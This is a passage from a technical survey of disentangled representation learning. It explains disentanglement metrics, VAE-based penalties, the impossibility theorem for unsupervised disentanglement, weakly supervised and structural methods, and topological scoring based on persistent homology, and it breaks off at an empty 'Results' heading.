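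|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With lasso, InfoGAN is clearly the best model and has the lowest prediction error. With random forests, its lead in disentanglement over the β-VAE almost disappears, and both kinds of VAE predict the factors better. This is probably because the VAEs contain much of the information in a form that a linear predictor can't use.

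Lasso has other weaknesses. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, DCI with lasso gave codes of pure noise disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3, because lasso's weights differ by chance even when its predictions are useless. It also gave the duplicated angle codes perfect completeness, since lasso needs only one copy and discards the others. Random forests avoid these problems, but they need more computing time and careful tuning. A forest that overfits its training data makes the code look less disentangled than it is.

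Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly for continuous latents, so most public implementations divide each latent's range into bins and count the images in each. Locatello and colleagues used 20 bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) followed them on dSprites but used 50 on another dataset. The number of bins can change the score a great deal. With 20 equal bins, the latent that stores 32 × column + row keeps about 3.9 of its 5 bits about the column but less than 0.1 bits about the row, because each bin covers more than a full column. Its MIG then falls from 1 to about 0.4. The lower score suits an entangled code better, but the score fell only because the bins are too coarse to separate the rows.

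Binning can also lower the score of a good representation. Carbonneau and colleagues stretched each latent so that most images fell into the middle bins, while each latent still followed exactly one factor in the right order. Many scores fell even though the representation was as well separated as before. SAP's score also fell, but the cause was its straight-line fit rather than binning.

The noise in a VAE's codes lowers a latent's mutual information with a factor, even if the latent encodes only that factor. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for the noisy codes, but Locatello and colleagues calculated it from the means, to match the other scores. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds that noise lowers MIG. Two papers can therefore correctly report different MIG values for the same model.

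The scores require labels for every factor. Locatello and colleagues found them fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable with 100. The FactorVAE score also needs groups of images that share the same value of a factor. These are easy to find in dSprites, which contains every combination of factor values, but scarce in ordinary photographs.

In real data, some factors will have no labels. Carbonneau and colleagues tested perfectly separated codes with labels for only some of the eight factors, and the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and DCI performed well. But the test didn't include latents that mix labelled and unlabelled factors. If a latent encodes both an object's size and an unlabelled shadow, DCI disentanglement can still give it a perfect score, because size is the only labelled factor the latent helps to predict.

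Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that works without labels, and the topological score of Zhou and colleagues is partly meant to provide one. Kim and Mnih still considered scores that use labels valuable as a standard for checking those that don't.

### Repairs and current use

Several variants of MIG add the check it lacks. MIG-sup, for example, measures the gap along each row of the table instead of down each column, and researchers report it alongside MIG. In the worked example, the row gaps of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45 average 0.57, close to the DCI disentanglement of 0.56. But a simple average gives spare latents the same weight as useful ones, and Carbonneau and colleagues found no objective threshold for excluding them.

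Eastwood and others extended their framework in *DCI-ES* (2023), partly to address its dependence on the predictor. They added explicitness, which measures how powerful a predictor must be to recover the factors, and size, which compares the number of factors with the length of the code. A large random forest may recover the factors equally well from two codes, but if a simple predictor such as a linear model can do so from only one of them, that code is more explicit.

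*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu and others, 2023) introduced InfoMEC, which measures modularity, compactness and explicitness separately. These are the same three properties that DCI measures under other names. The first two scores use a ratio of mutual information values instead of a gap. The modularity score divides each latent's largest value by the sum of its values across all factors, then averages the results and rescales the average so that an even spread gives 0. The worked table scores about 0.80 for modularity and 0.52 for compactness. Because the ratio uses every value in the row or column, it can also distinguish two copies of a factor from four.

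Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best overall choice and advise great caution with intervention-based scores. They also want papers to report each property and each factor separately, because an average can't show whether a model is mediocre on every factor or fails badly on one. Locatello and colleagues also recommend the DCI calculation, ideally computed with both tree importances and mutual information.

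The older scores remain in use despite these recommendations. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG separately for each hidden variable, and *Disentangling Hippocampal Shape Variations* (2024) uses SAP to evaluate a model of the hippocampus in people with neurological disorders.

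## Can the factors be found in unlabelled data?

Most disentanglement methods train without labels, although the scores used to evaluate them need labels. The best-known methods add a penalty to the VAE loss in the hope that the encoding with the lowest loss will also separate the images' factors, but this is not guaranteed in general. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors, so every method that finds them relies on some further assumption about the model or the data.

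### Penalties on the VAE loss

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The KL term penalises the information a latent carries about the image. If a latent's values have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, and its noise σ is the same for every image, its average KL divergence is −ln σ. Halving the noise therefore adds about 0.69 to the loss of an ordinary VAE, but about 2.8 to the loss of a β-VAE with β = 4. As a result, a β-VAE tends to lose fine detail that an ordinary VAE would keep.

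*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the intuition behind accepting this trade-off, which is that the true factors should be the most efficient code that still allows good reconstruction. A variant called AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on the KL term and gradually relaxes it, so the encoder should pick up one factor at a time, beginning with the one that reduces the reconstruction error most.

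Chen and colleagues showed that the KL term combines three different costs. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and $q(z_j)$ the distribution of latent $j$ alone. If the latents are independent under the prior, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

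The identity follows from writing one ratio as a product of three,

$$\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z)} = \frac{q(z\mid x)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\cdot\prod_j\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)},$$

then taking logarithms and averaging over images and codes. The middle term is the total correlation. Index-code mutual information, $I(x;z)$, is how much a code reveals about which image it came from, and dimension-wise KL, the sum at the end, is how far each latent's own distribution lies from the prior.

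The β-VAE raises the price of all three, including the information that the decoder needs. β-TCVAE, the method of Chen and colleagues, and FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, raise only the price of total correlation. As Locatello and colleagues write it, both add the same penalty to the ordinary VAE loss:

$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

For two latents with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, total correlation equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. It is 0 for ρ = 0, about 0.22 for ρ = 0.6 and about 0.83 for ρ = 0.9.

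The two methods differ in how they estimate this quantity. An exact value of $q(z)$ for a single code would require a pass over every training image. β-TCVAE approximates it from the current batch, which is cheap but biased. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, on two kinds of codes: real ones, and shuffled ones that combine latents from different randomly chosen images. Shuffling destroys any dependence between the latents. If $D(z)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is real, then for a perfect discriminator

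$$\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)} = \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)},$$

and the average logarithm of this ratio over real codes is the total correlation. With independent latents, shuffling makes no difference, $D$ is ½ everywhere and the estimate is 0. In practice the estimate is only as good as the discriminator, which has to keep up with an encoder that is still changing.

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise information about the input no more than an ordinary VAE does, so they should lose less detail than a β-VAE whose latents are equally independent. Kim and Mnih argued that penalising information is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement, and they reported a better trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction. But the total correlation penalty can also reduce detail. A latent of pure noise is independent of all the others, so if the penalty's weight γ is large enough, the model can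 lower its loss by discarding information.

Noise can also hide dependence. Suppose the means of two latents have variance 0.5 and correlation 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.5 to each. The noisy codes then have a correlation of 0.4 and a total correlation of about 0.09, compared with 0.51 for the means. This matters because researchers usually penalise dependence between the noisy codes but use the means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes and raised that of the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, from Kumar and colleagues, which directly penalises covariance between the means.

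### The impossibility theorem

The 45° rotation in the discussion of statistical independence produced independent latents that still mixed the factors. Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem that generalises this example. If the factors $z = (z_1,\dots,z_d)$ are independent and have a density, and $d \geq 2$, then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ that map the set of possible factor values onto itself and give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, even though every component of $f(z)$ depends on every factor ($\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$).

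The rotation also shows why this defeats every method that trains only on unlabelled data. Let $a$ be the size of a disk and $b$ its brightness, both independent and standard normal, and let

$$a' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $a$ and $b$ depends only on $a^2+b^2$. A rotation preserves both this sum and area, so $a'$ and $b'$ are also independent standard normal variables.

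Now let $g(a,b)$ be the process that draws a disk of size $a$ and brightness $b$. Define another process that undoes the rotation before drawing:

$$g'(a',b') = g\left(\frac{a'+b'}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{b'-a'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

If $a'$ and $b'$ are independent standard normal draws, then so are the two values inside $g$, and $g'$ produces every image with the same probability as $g$. But raising $b'$ alone makes the disk larger and brighter, and raising $a'$ alone makes it larger and dimmer.

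An encoder that recovers size and brightness is perfectly disentangled if $g$ made the images, and completely entangled if $g'$ made them. The two processes produce identical data, so even infinitely many images would give no reason to prefer one over the other. People prefer size and brightness because of what they already know about disks, which isn't in the distribution of the images.

For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the results, and converts them back. For example, take two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes about (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the uniform scale. Raising only the second factor to 0.6 gives about (0.77, 0.86), so both new variables change.

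Similar results were already known from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. ICA can recover the signals if the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this fails in general for nonlinear mixing, and a process that turns size and position into pixels is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is to explicitly construct a second set of factors that is completely entangled with the first.

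The theorem covers arbitrary data and models, so a particular method might still succeed on a particular kind of data. Success requires an inductive bias that favours one solution, and data for which that solution is the right one. An ordinary VAE already has such a bias. Its encoder adds independent noise to each latent. If size must be encoded much more precisely than brightness, rotating the code would make the noise in the two latents correlated. The encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so the rotated code has a different loss on the same data. Whether the preferred axes match the factors depends on the data. A topological loss, or a decoder that preserves local distances, might provide another useful bias.

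### How well do the penalties work in practice?

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing biases are enough, using the same collection of more than 12,000 models on which they compared the disentanglement scores. The models came from six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They ran each method on every dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each, which determine a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. All models had the same network architecture and ten latents.

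No method was consistently best. The ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. These percentages depend on the range of strengths the researchers fixed in advance, and some methods might have done better with other values. Still, changing the random seed could affect a model's score more than switching to a different published method.

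This variation matters because good runs are hard to recognise without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall loss and total correlation can be calculated without labels, but they had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. There was also no reliable rule for choosing the penalty strength.

Another option is to choose the settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. On a different dataset, settings chosen this way matched or beat a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% of the time if the models were also judged by a different score. Transfer worked well between dSprites and a version with coloured sprites, which fits what Gondal and colleagues found for renderings and photographs in MPI3D. In both cases the datasets had nearly the same factors. Even then, a model with good settings can do badly because of its random seed.

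Locatello and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a longer version of the study, which covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets. They also objected to a common way of reporting results. Tuning a method with a labelled score uses labels, even if the training loss does not. Reporting a single well-separated model shows that such a model exists, but not how users can find one on their own data.

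### Labels, pairs and context

A few labels can resolve the ambiguity. In the disk example, one labelled image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ is enough to distinguish the two codes, because the rotated code assigns that image the values (0.71, 0.71). Real codes can mix factors in more complicated ways and need more labels. Researchers can add labels to the training loss as an extra term or use them to select among trained models, though selection needs enough labels for a stable score. Both uses require someone to name and measure the factors, which Locatello and colleagues point out may be hard for data that people find harder to interpret than images.

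Weak supervision provides information about how images are related, but not the values of their factors. Suppose two images show disks of the same size but different brightness. In the correct code only one latent differs between them, while in the rotated code both do. A loss that limits the number of latents that change within a pair will favour the correct code. This assumes that somebody can collect pairs that differ in only a few factors, for instance from neighbouring frames of a video. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes a stricter earlier method that needed pairs differing in exactly one factor, which limits it to datasets with enough combinations of factor values. Pairs also cannot separate two factors that always change together.

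Another source of information is an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside each image, such as the time or place of recording. Methods in nonlinear ICA assume that the factors are independent once this variable is known, but that their distributions change with it. Suppose size has variance 1 in one place and 4 in another, while brightness always has variance 1. The rotated latents are independent in the first place but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so requiring independence in both places rules out the rotation. If both variances had changed by the same factor, the second place would have added no information.

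The best-known method of this kind is iVAE, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its prior depends on the auxiliary variable, while the priors in the β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE are the same for every image.

### Known actions and sparse effects

Scientists often learn a system's properties by acting on it, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* builds a method on this idea. The model receives an observation of a system and the name of an action, and must predict the outcome. In a simple example, one action measures the gravitational force on an object, $mg$, which depends only on its mass $m$, and the other measures the force of an electric field on it, $qE$, which depends only on its charge $q$.

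The theory considers representations that use no more latents for an action than its outcome requires. The code $(m,\ q)$ qualifies, but $(m,\ m+q)$ does not, because predicting the electric measurement, a single number, would require both latents. By the paper's theorem, latents shared by several actions are separate from all the other latents in every such representation. Performing two actions together counts as a further action. If an experimenter can measure gravity, electricity or both together, the theorem separates mass from charge. If electricity can only be measured together with gravity, $(m,\ m+q)$ also qualifies, and the theorem guarantees only that the mass is separated.

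A network called VAIR does this with two encoders. One computes the latents' means from the observation, and the other computes their noise levels from the action alone. The KL term penalises precision, so training adds noise to the latents that are not needed for a given action.

In a test with four factors, one action depended on factors 1 and 2, and the other on factors 2, 3 and 4. VAIR separated factor 2 almost completely in 20 runs. It mixed factors 3 and 4, which neither the theorem nor the method is meant to separate. A VAE with a total correlation penalty and no actions did not fully separate the factors.

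In a simulated physics experiment, the actions were a collision and a capacitor's electric field, and the model had to predict the object's path. It learned the mass $m$ and the ratio $q/m$ rather than $m$ and the charge $q$, because a charged object's path in an electric field depends only on that ratio. Adding a strong background magnetic field made the outcomes of both actions depend on mass and charge, and the latents mixed the two. The available actions therefore largely determine which factors the model can find. The guarantee applies to idealised representations, and the argument that VAIR approximates them is heuristic.

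In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) assume instead that each parameter of a physical system directly affects only a few parts of it. Suppose parameter $\theta_0$ influences only quantity $x_0$, and $\theta_1$ only $x_1$. A model whose latents are $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ needs two causal links. If its latents are $\tfrac12(\theta_0+\theta_1)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta_0-\theta_1)$, each quantity depends on both latents, so the model needs four. They therefore look for the model with the fewest links among those that predict the system's motion well enough.

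Fewer links only help if the real system is sparse in the right way. The condition for parameter $i$ is

$$\bigcap_{a\in \mathrm{Ch}(i)} \mathrm{Pa}(a) = \{i\},$$

where $\mathrm{Ch}(i)$ is the set of quantities that the parameter influences and $\mathrm{Pa}(a)$ the set of parameters that influence quantity $a$. In other words, no other parameter may influence everything that $i$ influences. If every parameter affects every quantity, the condition fails and mixed parameters need no extra links.

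Baumgartner and colleagues weaken this condition by letting the links depend on the state of the system. When balls bounce off each other, for example, a ball's mass matters only during a collision and only to the balls involved. There are few links at any one moment, even though almost everything may affect everything else over a whole trajectory.

They tested the idea on four simulated systems with eight seeds each. Their method, SPARTAN, which allows links to change, consistently found nearly one-to-one matches between latents and true parameters. A competing method with fixed links did so only on the two systems that meet the stricter condition. A transformer with no explicit penalty on links also did well on the bouncing balls, perhaps because its attention already tends to ignore irrelevant inputs. All the models predicted the motion about equally well, so prediction error would not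 have shown which had separated the parameters. The theory requires the number of parameters to be known in advance.

### Correlated factors

Penalties on total correlation assume that the factors are independent. In the earlier example of height and weight, the code that keeps the two factors separate has a total correlation of 0.22, while the code that mixes them has none. With γ = 10, the penalty is therefore 2.2 higher for the correct code. Träuble and others found in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021) that the latents of models trained on correlated factors reflected the correlation, and that weak supervision during training or a few labels afterwards could correct it.

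In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2023), Roth and others replaced independence with a weaker requirement on the support, which is the set of values that can occur at all. The support is factorised if every value of one latent can occur with every value of the others, however rarely:

$$\mathcal{S}(z) = \mathcal{S}(z_1)\times\mathcal{S}(z_2)\times\cdots\times\mathcal{S}(z_d).$$

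Height and weight can satisfy this condition while being correlated, because tall, light people are uncommon but do exist. The HFS loss takes a batch of codes and, for each pair of latents, forms every combination of their values in the batch. It then measures the distance from the most isolated combination to the nearest real code, which is a form of Hausdorff distance.

Suppose a batch has 100 images and two factors with values 0 and 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur 45 times each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) five times each. The total correlation is about 0.37, but the HFS loss of the correct code is zero because all four combinations occur. Rotating the codes by 45° gives (0, 0), (0, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Combining the first latent of (0, 0) with the second latent of (0.71, 0.71) then gives (0, 0.71), which is 0.71 from the nearest real code, so the loss favours the correct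 code over the rotated one. Shrinking the codes would also reduce these distances, so some other part of training has to prevent it.

Assuming factorised support does not avoid the impossibility theorem. Two independent normal factors can take any pair of values, and so can their rotated versions, so the support is still factorised after rotation. Two independent uniform factors fill a square. A simple rotation would tilt the square, but the theorem's functions mix the factors while mapping the square onto itself. The Hausdorff factorised support (HFS) objective can still rule out some wrong codes, and a network may never learn the more complicated ones that remain. The assumption of factorised support may also be false, since some combinations of factors never occur.

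### Remixing images

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, use factorised support differently. Their method encodes two images, takes some latents from one and the rest from the other, and decodes the mixture. If the latents match the factors, the decoded image should be realistic. With the rotated code above, the mixture (0, 0.71) corresponds to factor values of 0.5 and 0.5. If 0 and 1 stand for a square and a heart, no image has a value of 0.5.

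A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from images, is trained on the same unlabelled dataset and used to assess whether the mixed images look realistic. Each mixed image is also encoded again, and a second loss requires the new code to match the mixed code more closely than the codes of other images. Without this requirement, the decoder could produce any realistic image without using the latents.

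The method replaces labels with a rule for mixing the latents of two images. For attributes such as colour and size, the latent in each numbered position must come from exactly one of the two images, because an object has only one size. For scenes with several objects, any latent from one image can replace any latent from the other, because objects are interchangeable. On 3D Shapes, the rule for attributes gave a DCI disentanglement score of 0.887, while the rule for objects gave 0.127. In the main comparison, the method scored 0.837 on 3D Shapes and 0.458 on MPI3D, compared with 0.723 and 0.337 for the best competing method.

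The rules can also be combined. Jung and colleagues created a dataset of scenes with several objects in four artistic styles, and reserved one latent for style. Swapping that latent between images transferred the right style 96.5% of the time, compared with at most 12.2% for the other methods. But the rule encodes knowledge about the data, including which latents should stand for attributes and which for objects. Choosing a rule is easier than labelling thousands of images, but the result depends heavily on the choice, as the gap between 0.887 and 0.127 shows.

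### Codes with few values

Many factors in the test datasets have only a few values, and a method can build this into the code. In the example with two yes/no factors, each latent needs two values in the correct code and three in the rotated code. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, the 2023 paper that introduced InfoMEC, proposes a model called QLAE that restricts each latent to a small set of learned values. This favours codes that need few values per latent. The assumption is that a modest number of values per latent can describe the data well, which is less natural for a continuous property such as an angle.

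Velasquez Olivera and colleagues combine quantisation with an older way of representing symbols as vectors. In a holographic reduced representation, a fixed random vector $s_i$ stands for a role, such as "colour", and another vector $v_i$ for its value, such as "red". An operation called binding, written ⊗, combines the two into a vector of the same length, and the code is the sum of all the bound pairs:

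$$z = s_1\otimes v_1 + s_2\otimes v_2 + \cdots + s_m\otimes v_m.$$

Applying an approximate inverse of $s_i$ to $z$ recovers a noisy copy of $v_i$. A small network removes part of the noise, and the model replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list of values. It then binds the chosen values to their roles again and decodes the sum. No one assigns $s_1$ to colour in advance, so the roles acquire their meanings during training.

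The researchers compared this model with QLAE, β-VAE, β-TCVAE and VQ-VAE, another autoencoder with quantised codes, on four datasets of artificial scenes and photographs. Averages over five seeds were as follows:

| Model | InfoMEC modularity | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| QLAE | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Holographic model | 0.68 | 0.67 |

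All three quantised models did much better than the VAEs on DCI disentanglement, so most of the improvement on that score may come from quantisation rather than binding. The holographic model was not the best on every dataset. On the version of MPI3D with complex real objects, its modularity was 0.51, compared with 0.56 for QLAE.

The experiments still used some information that a user without labels would lack. Every model had 1.5 times as many latents as there were factors, which requires knowing the number of factors. The researchers also tuned one setting for each model and dataset and kept the value that performed best. If they chose that value using disentanglement scores, the tuning relied on labels, a practice that Locatello and colleagues criticised.

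To support their design, Velasquez Olivera and colleagues prove that the random noise in the values recovered from a single image becomes nearly independent as the vectors get longer. This doesn't show that the method separates the factors, because the noise in an ordinary VAE is exactly independent in this sense, and a VAE can still mix them. They call their explanation partial and leave a formal link to identifiability (whether a method must recover the true factors) for future work.

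## What can the shape of the data reveal about its factors?

Zhou and colleagues proposed a disentanglement score that needs neither labels nor an encoder. To compute it, they fix one latent at several values, decode many images for each value, and compare the topological shapes of the resulting sets of images.

### Pieces, holes and homeomorphisms

Topology studies the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is bent or stretched but can change when it is cut or glued. The simplest are the number of connected pieces and the number of holes. A capital O has one piece and one hole, while a lower-case i has two pieces and no hole, whatever the size of the letters.

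Two shapes count as the same if there is a homeomorphism between them, meaning a continuous map that pairs every point of one shape with exactly one point of the other and has a continuous inverse. Stretching a circle into the outline of a square is a homeomorphism, but joining the ends of a string to make a circle is not, because it sends both ends to the same point. A homeomorphism can change distances, so the rim of a coin is homeomorphic to a racetrack.

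A one-dimensional hole is a loop that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape, like the loop around a circle. A two-dimensional hole is an enclosed cavity, like the inside of a hollow ball. Homology is the branch of algebra that counts pieces and holes of each dimension. Homeomorphic shapes always have the same counts, but so can shapes that are not homeomorphic, such as a line segment and a filled disc, which both have one piece and no holes.

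Researchers treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like random static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension that looks flat from close up. Sliding a heart shape from left to right across an image traces an open curve in the space, and rotating it through a full circle traces a closed loop.

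Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) point out in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* that the hypothesis may fail, but add that one can still compute the topology of a sample, since the calculation needs only points and distances.

### Persistent homology

In a finite sample, each point is a separate piece and there are no holes. Recovering the shape behind the sample requires connecting points that are close together, and the result depends on the scale, which is the distance within which points are connected. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single scale by going through all of them and recording the scales at which each piece or hole appears and disappears.

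A common rule, the Vietoris–Rips rule, connects any group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most $t$. Two points form an edge, three a filled triangle, and four a solid tetrahedron. For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, increasing $t$ from zero has these effects:

- Below $t = 1$ nothing is connected, so there are four pieces.
- At $t = 1$ the four sides appear. They join the corners into one piece and form a loop around an empty middle.
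- At $t = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ the two diagonals appear, and with them every triangle. The triangles fill the loop.

The barcode lists these events as intervals, or bars. The square has four bars for pieces, all starting at 0. Three end at 1, where the pieces merge, and the fourth never ends, because one piece always remains. The square also has one bar for loops, from 1 to 1.41.

Long bars usually reflect the underlying shape, and short ones often arise by chance from sampling. The square's loop has a short bar because four points are too few to outline a loop well. With 60 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at about 0.10 and lasts until about 1.73.

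### Slices of a cylinder

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their idea with an open cylinder, like the side of a tin can. Two factors locate a point on it, the angle around the axis and the height. Fixing the angle leaves a vertical line, and fixing the height leaves a circle. Each such set of points is called a slice. Slices that fix the same factor all have the same shape, but that shape differs between the two factors.

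Image data can behave the same way. In one slice of dSprites, every sprite is in column 5. Moving all the sprites to column 20 produces another slice, and moving them back undoes the change. If sprites could move continuously, this would be a homeomorphism between the two slices. The same argument applies to a latent that depends only on the column.

Fixing a latent that mixes factors at different values can produce slices of different shapes. Suppose the cylinder has radius 1 and heights $h$ from 0 to 4, and a latent stores $u = h + \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle. Fixing $u = 2$ gives $h = 2 - \cos\theta$, which stays between 1 and 3, so the slice is a tilted closed loop. Fixing $u = 0.5$ gives $h = 0.5 - \cos\theta$, which is negative wherever $\cos\theta$ exceeds 0.5, so the slice is an open arc covering only the angles from 60° to 300°.

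But some mixtures leave the shape unchanged. If the latent stores $\theta + h$ instead, fixing it at any value leaves a piece of a helix, which is homeomorphic to a vertical line. The slices of the code $(\theta + h,\ h)$ therefore have the same shapes as those of $(\theta,\ h)$, although its first latent mixes angle and height. The slices of a spare latent with no effect on the image also all have the same shape, since they contain the same images.

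A correct latent can also have slices that differ in shape, if one factor has no effect at some values of another. For colours of a fixed lightness, fixing the saturation at any value above zero leaves a circle of hues, but at zero saturation the circle shrinks to a single grey, like the tip of a cone. Slices of constant shape are therefore evidence for a separate factor, but they don't prove it and aren't required for it.

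### From barcodes to relative living times

Comparing the slices requires a summary of their barcodes. Zhou and colleagues took their summary from *Geometry Score* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2018). *Geometry Score* compared real images with the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family of image generators that includes InfoGAN.

The first obstacle is the amount of computation. A sample of 5,000 images contains about 21 billion possible triangles. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore choose 64 images at random as landmarks, which allow only 41,664 triangles, and use the other images to decide which landmarks to connect. A group of landmarks $\sigma$ is connected if there is some image $w$, the witness, that satisfies

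$$d(w,l)^2 \le d(w,l')^2 + \alpha$$

for every landmark $l$ in the group and every landmark $l'$ outside it. With $\alpha = 0$, the group has to consist of the landmarks nearest to the witness. Raising $\alpha$ relaxes the condition and connects more groups, so $\alpha$ plays the part that the distance $t$ played for the square.

The relative living time of a number $i$ is the share of the range of $\alpha$ for which there are exactly $i$ holes:

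$$\mathrm{RLT}(i) = \frac{\text{length of } \{\alpha \in [0,\alpha_{\max}] : \text{there are } i \text{ holes}\}}{\alpha_{\max}}.$$

The shares add up to 1, so they can be read as a probability distribution over the number of holes. With $t$ in place of $\alpha$ and a range that ends at 1.41, the corners of the square have one loop for 29% of the range and none for the other 71%. Ending the range at 2 would reduce the one-loop share to 21%, so the endpoint needs to be chosen consistently.

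Because the landmarks are random, Khrulkov and Oseledets repeat the calculation, by default 10,000 times, and average the results. On five simple two-dimensional datasets, the most likely number of holes was always correct. They also trained a deliberately weak GAN on CelebA, and the faces it produced had little variety. The relative living times for these faces peaked at zero holes, while those for a better GAN's faces nearly matched those for the real photographs. So the method can detect differences between sets of images, although Khrulkov and Oseledets warn that the number of holes is less certain for complicated data than for the simple test shapes.

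Zhou and colleagues use 100 repeats. On a laptop, one repeat took Khrulkov and Oseledets about 0.9 seconds for the images of a single handwritten digit. At that speed, ten latents with ten slices each would take two and a half hours with 100 repeats and more than ten days with 10,000. Using 100 repeats instead of 10,000 makes the random error in each average about ten times as large.

### The score step by step

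The version without labels works as follows:

1. Fix one latent at a value, draw the other latents at random, and decode the codes into images. These images are a sample from one slice.
2. Pass the images through VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs, with its last three layers removed. This describes each image by 64 numbers, called features.
3. Compute the slice's relative living times from distances between the features, counting only one-dimensional holes.
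4. Repeat this for other values of the same latent, and combine the results into one distribution per latent.
5. Measure how much the distributions of each pair of latents differ.
6. Sort the latents into groups with similar topology, and compute the similarity within and between groups.
7. Subtract the similarity between groups from the similarity within them.

Steps 4 and 5 use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another. Suppose three latents always have one, two and ten holes. The sum of squared differences that Khrulkov and Oseledets used would be 2 for every pair. The Wasserstein distance would be 1 between the first two latents and 8 between the second and third, so it reflects how far apart the hole counts are.

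The average in step 4 is a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total squared distance from all the slices' distributions. For example, if one slice always has one hole and another always has three, the barycentre puts all the probability on two holes, whereas an ordinary average would give one hole and three holes a probability of one half each.

The cylinder example suggests looking for changes of shape among the slices of a single latent, but in the procedure as Ballester and colleagues summarise it, the later steps compare only the averages (barycentres) of different latents. A latent whose slices alternate between one hole and three would then look the same as one whose slices all have two. Such mixing would affect the score only if it also changed the average.

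For step 6, the score uses coclustering, which groups the rows and columns of a table at the same time. The result is a smaller table $M'$, where $M'_{ij}$ is the similarity between groups $i$ and $j$. The final score is

$$\mu = \sum_i M'_{ii} - \sum_{i \neq j} M'_{ij}.$$

If three groups have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 within them, and each of the six entries between them is 0.1, then $\mu$ is $2.6 - 0.6 = 2.0$. The score is high only when the members of each group are similar to one another but different from those of other groups. The score has no fixed upper limit and depends on the number of groups, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

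A supervised variant compares the latents with the true factors. It computes relative living times for slices of the real data, such as all dSprites images of one size, and builds a table with a row for each latent and a column for each factor. Coclustering matches latents to factors, and the same subtraction gives the score. Unlike the unlabelled version, this variant can show whether a latent's slices resemble those of a known factor. But it needs labels, and it assumes that the real data form a manifold, which Ballester and colleagues consider less realistic than the corresponding assumption about a decoder's output.

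### Results

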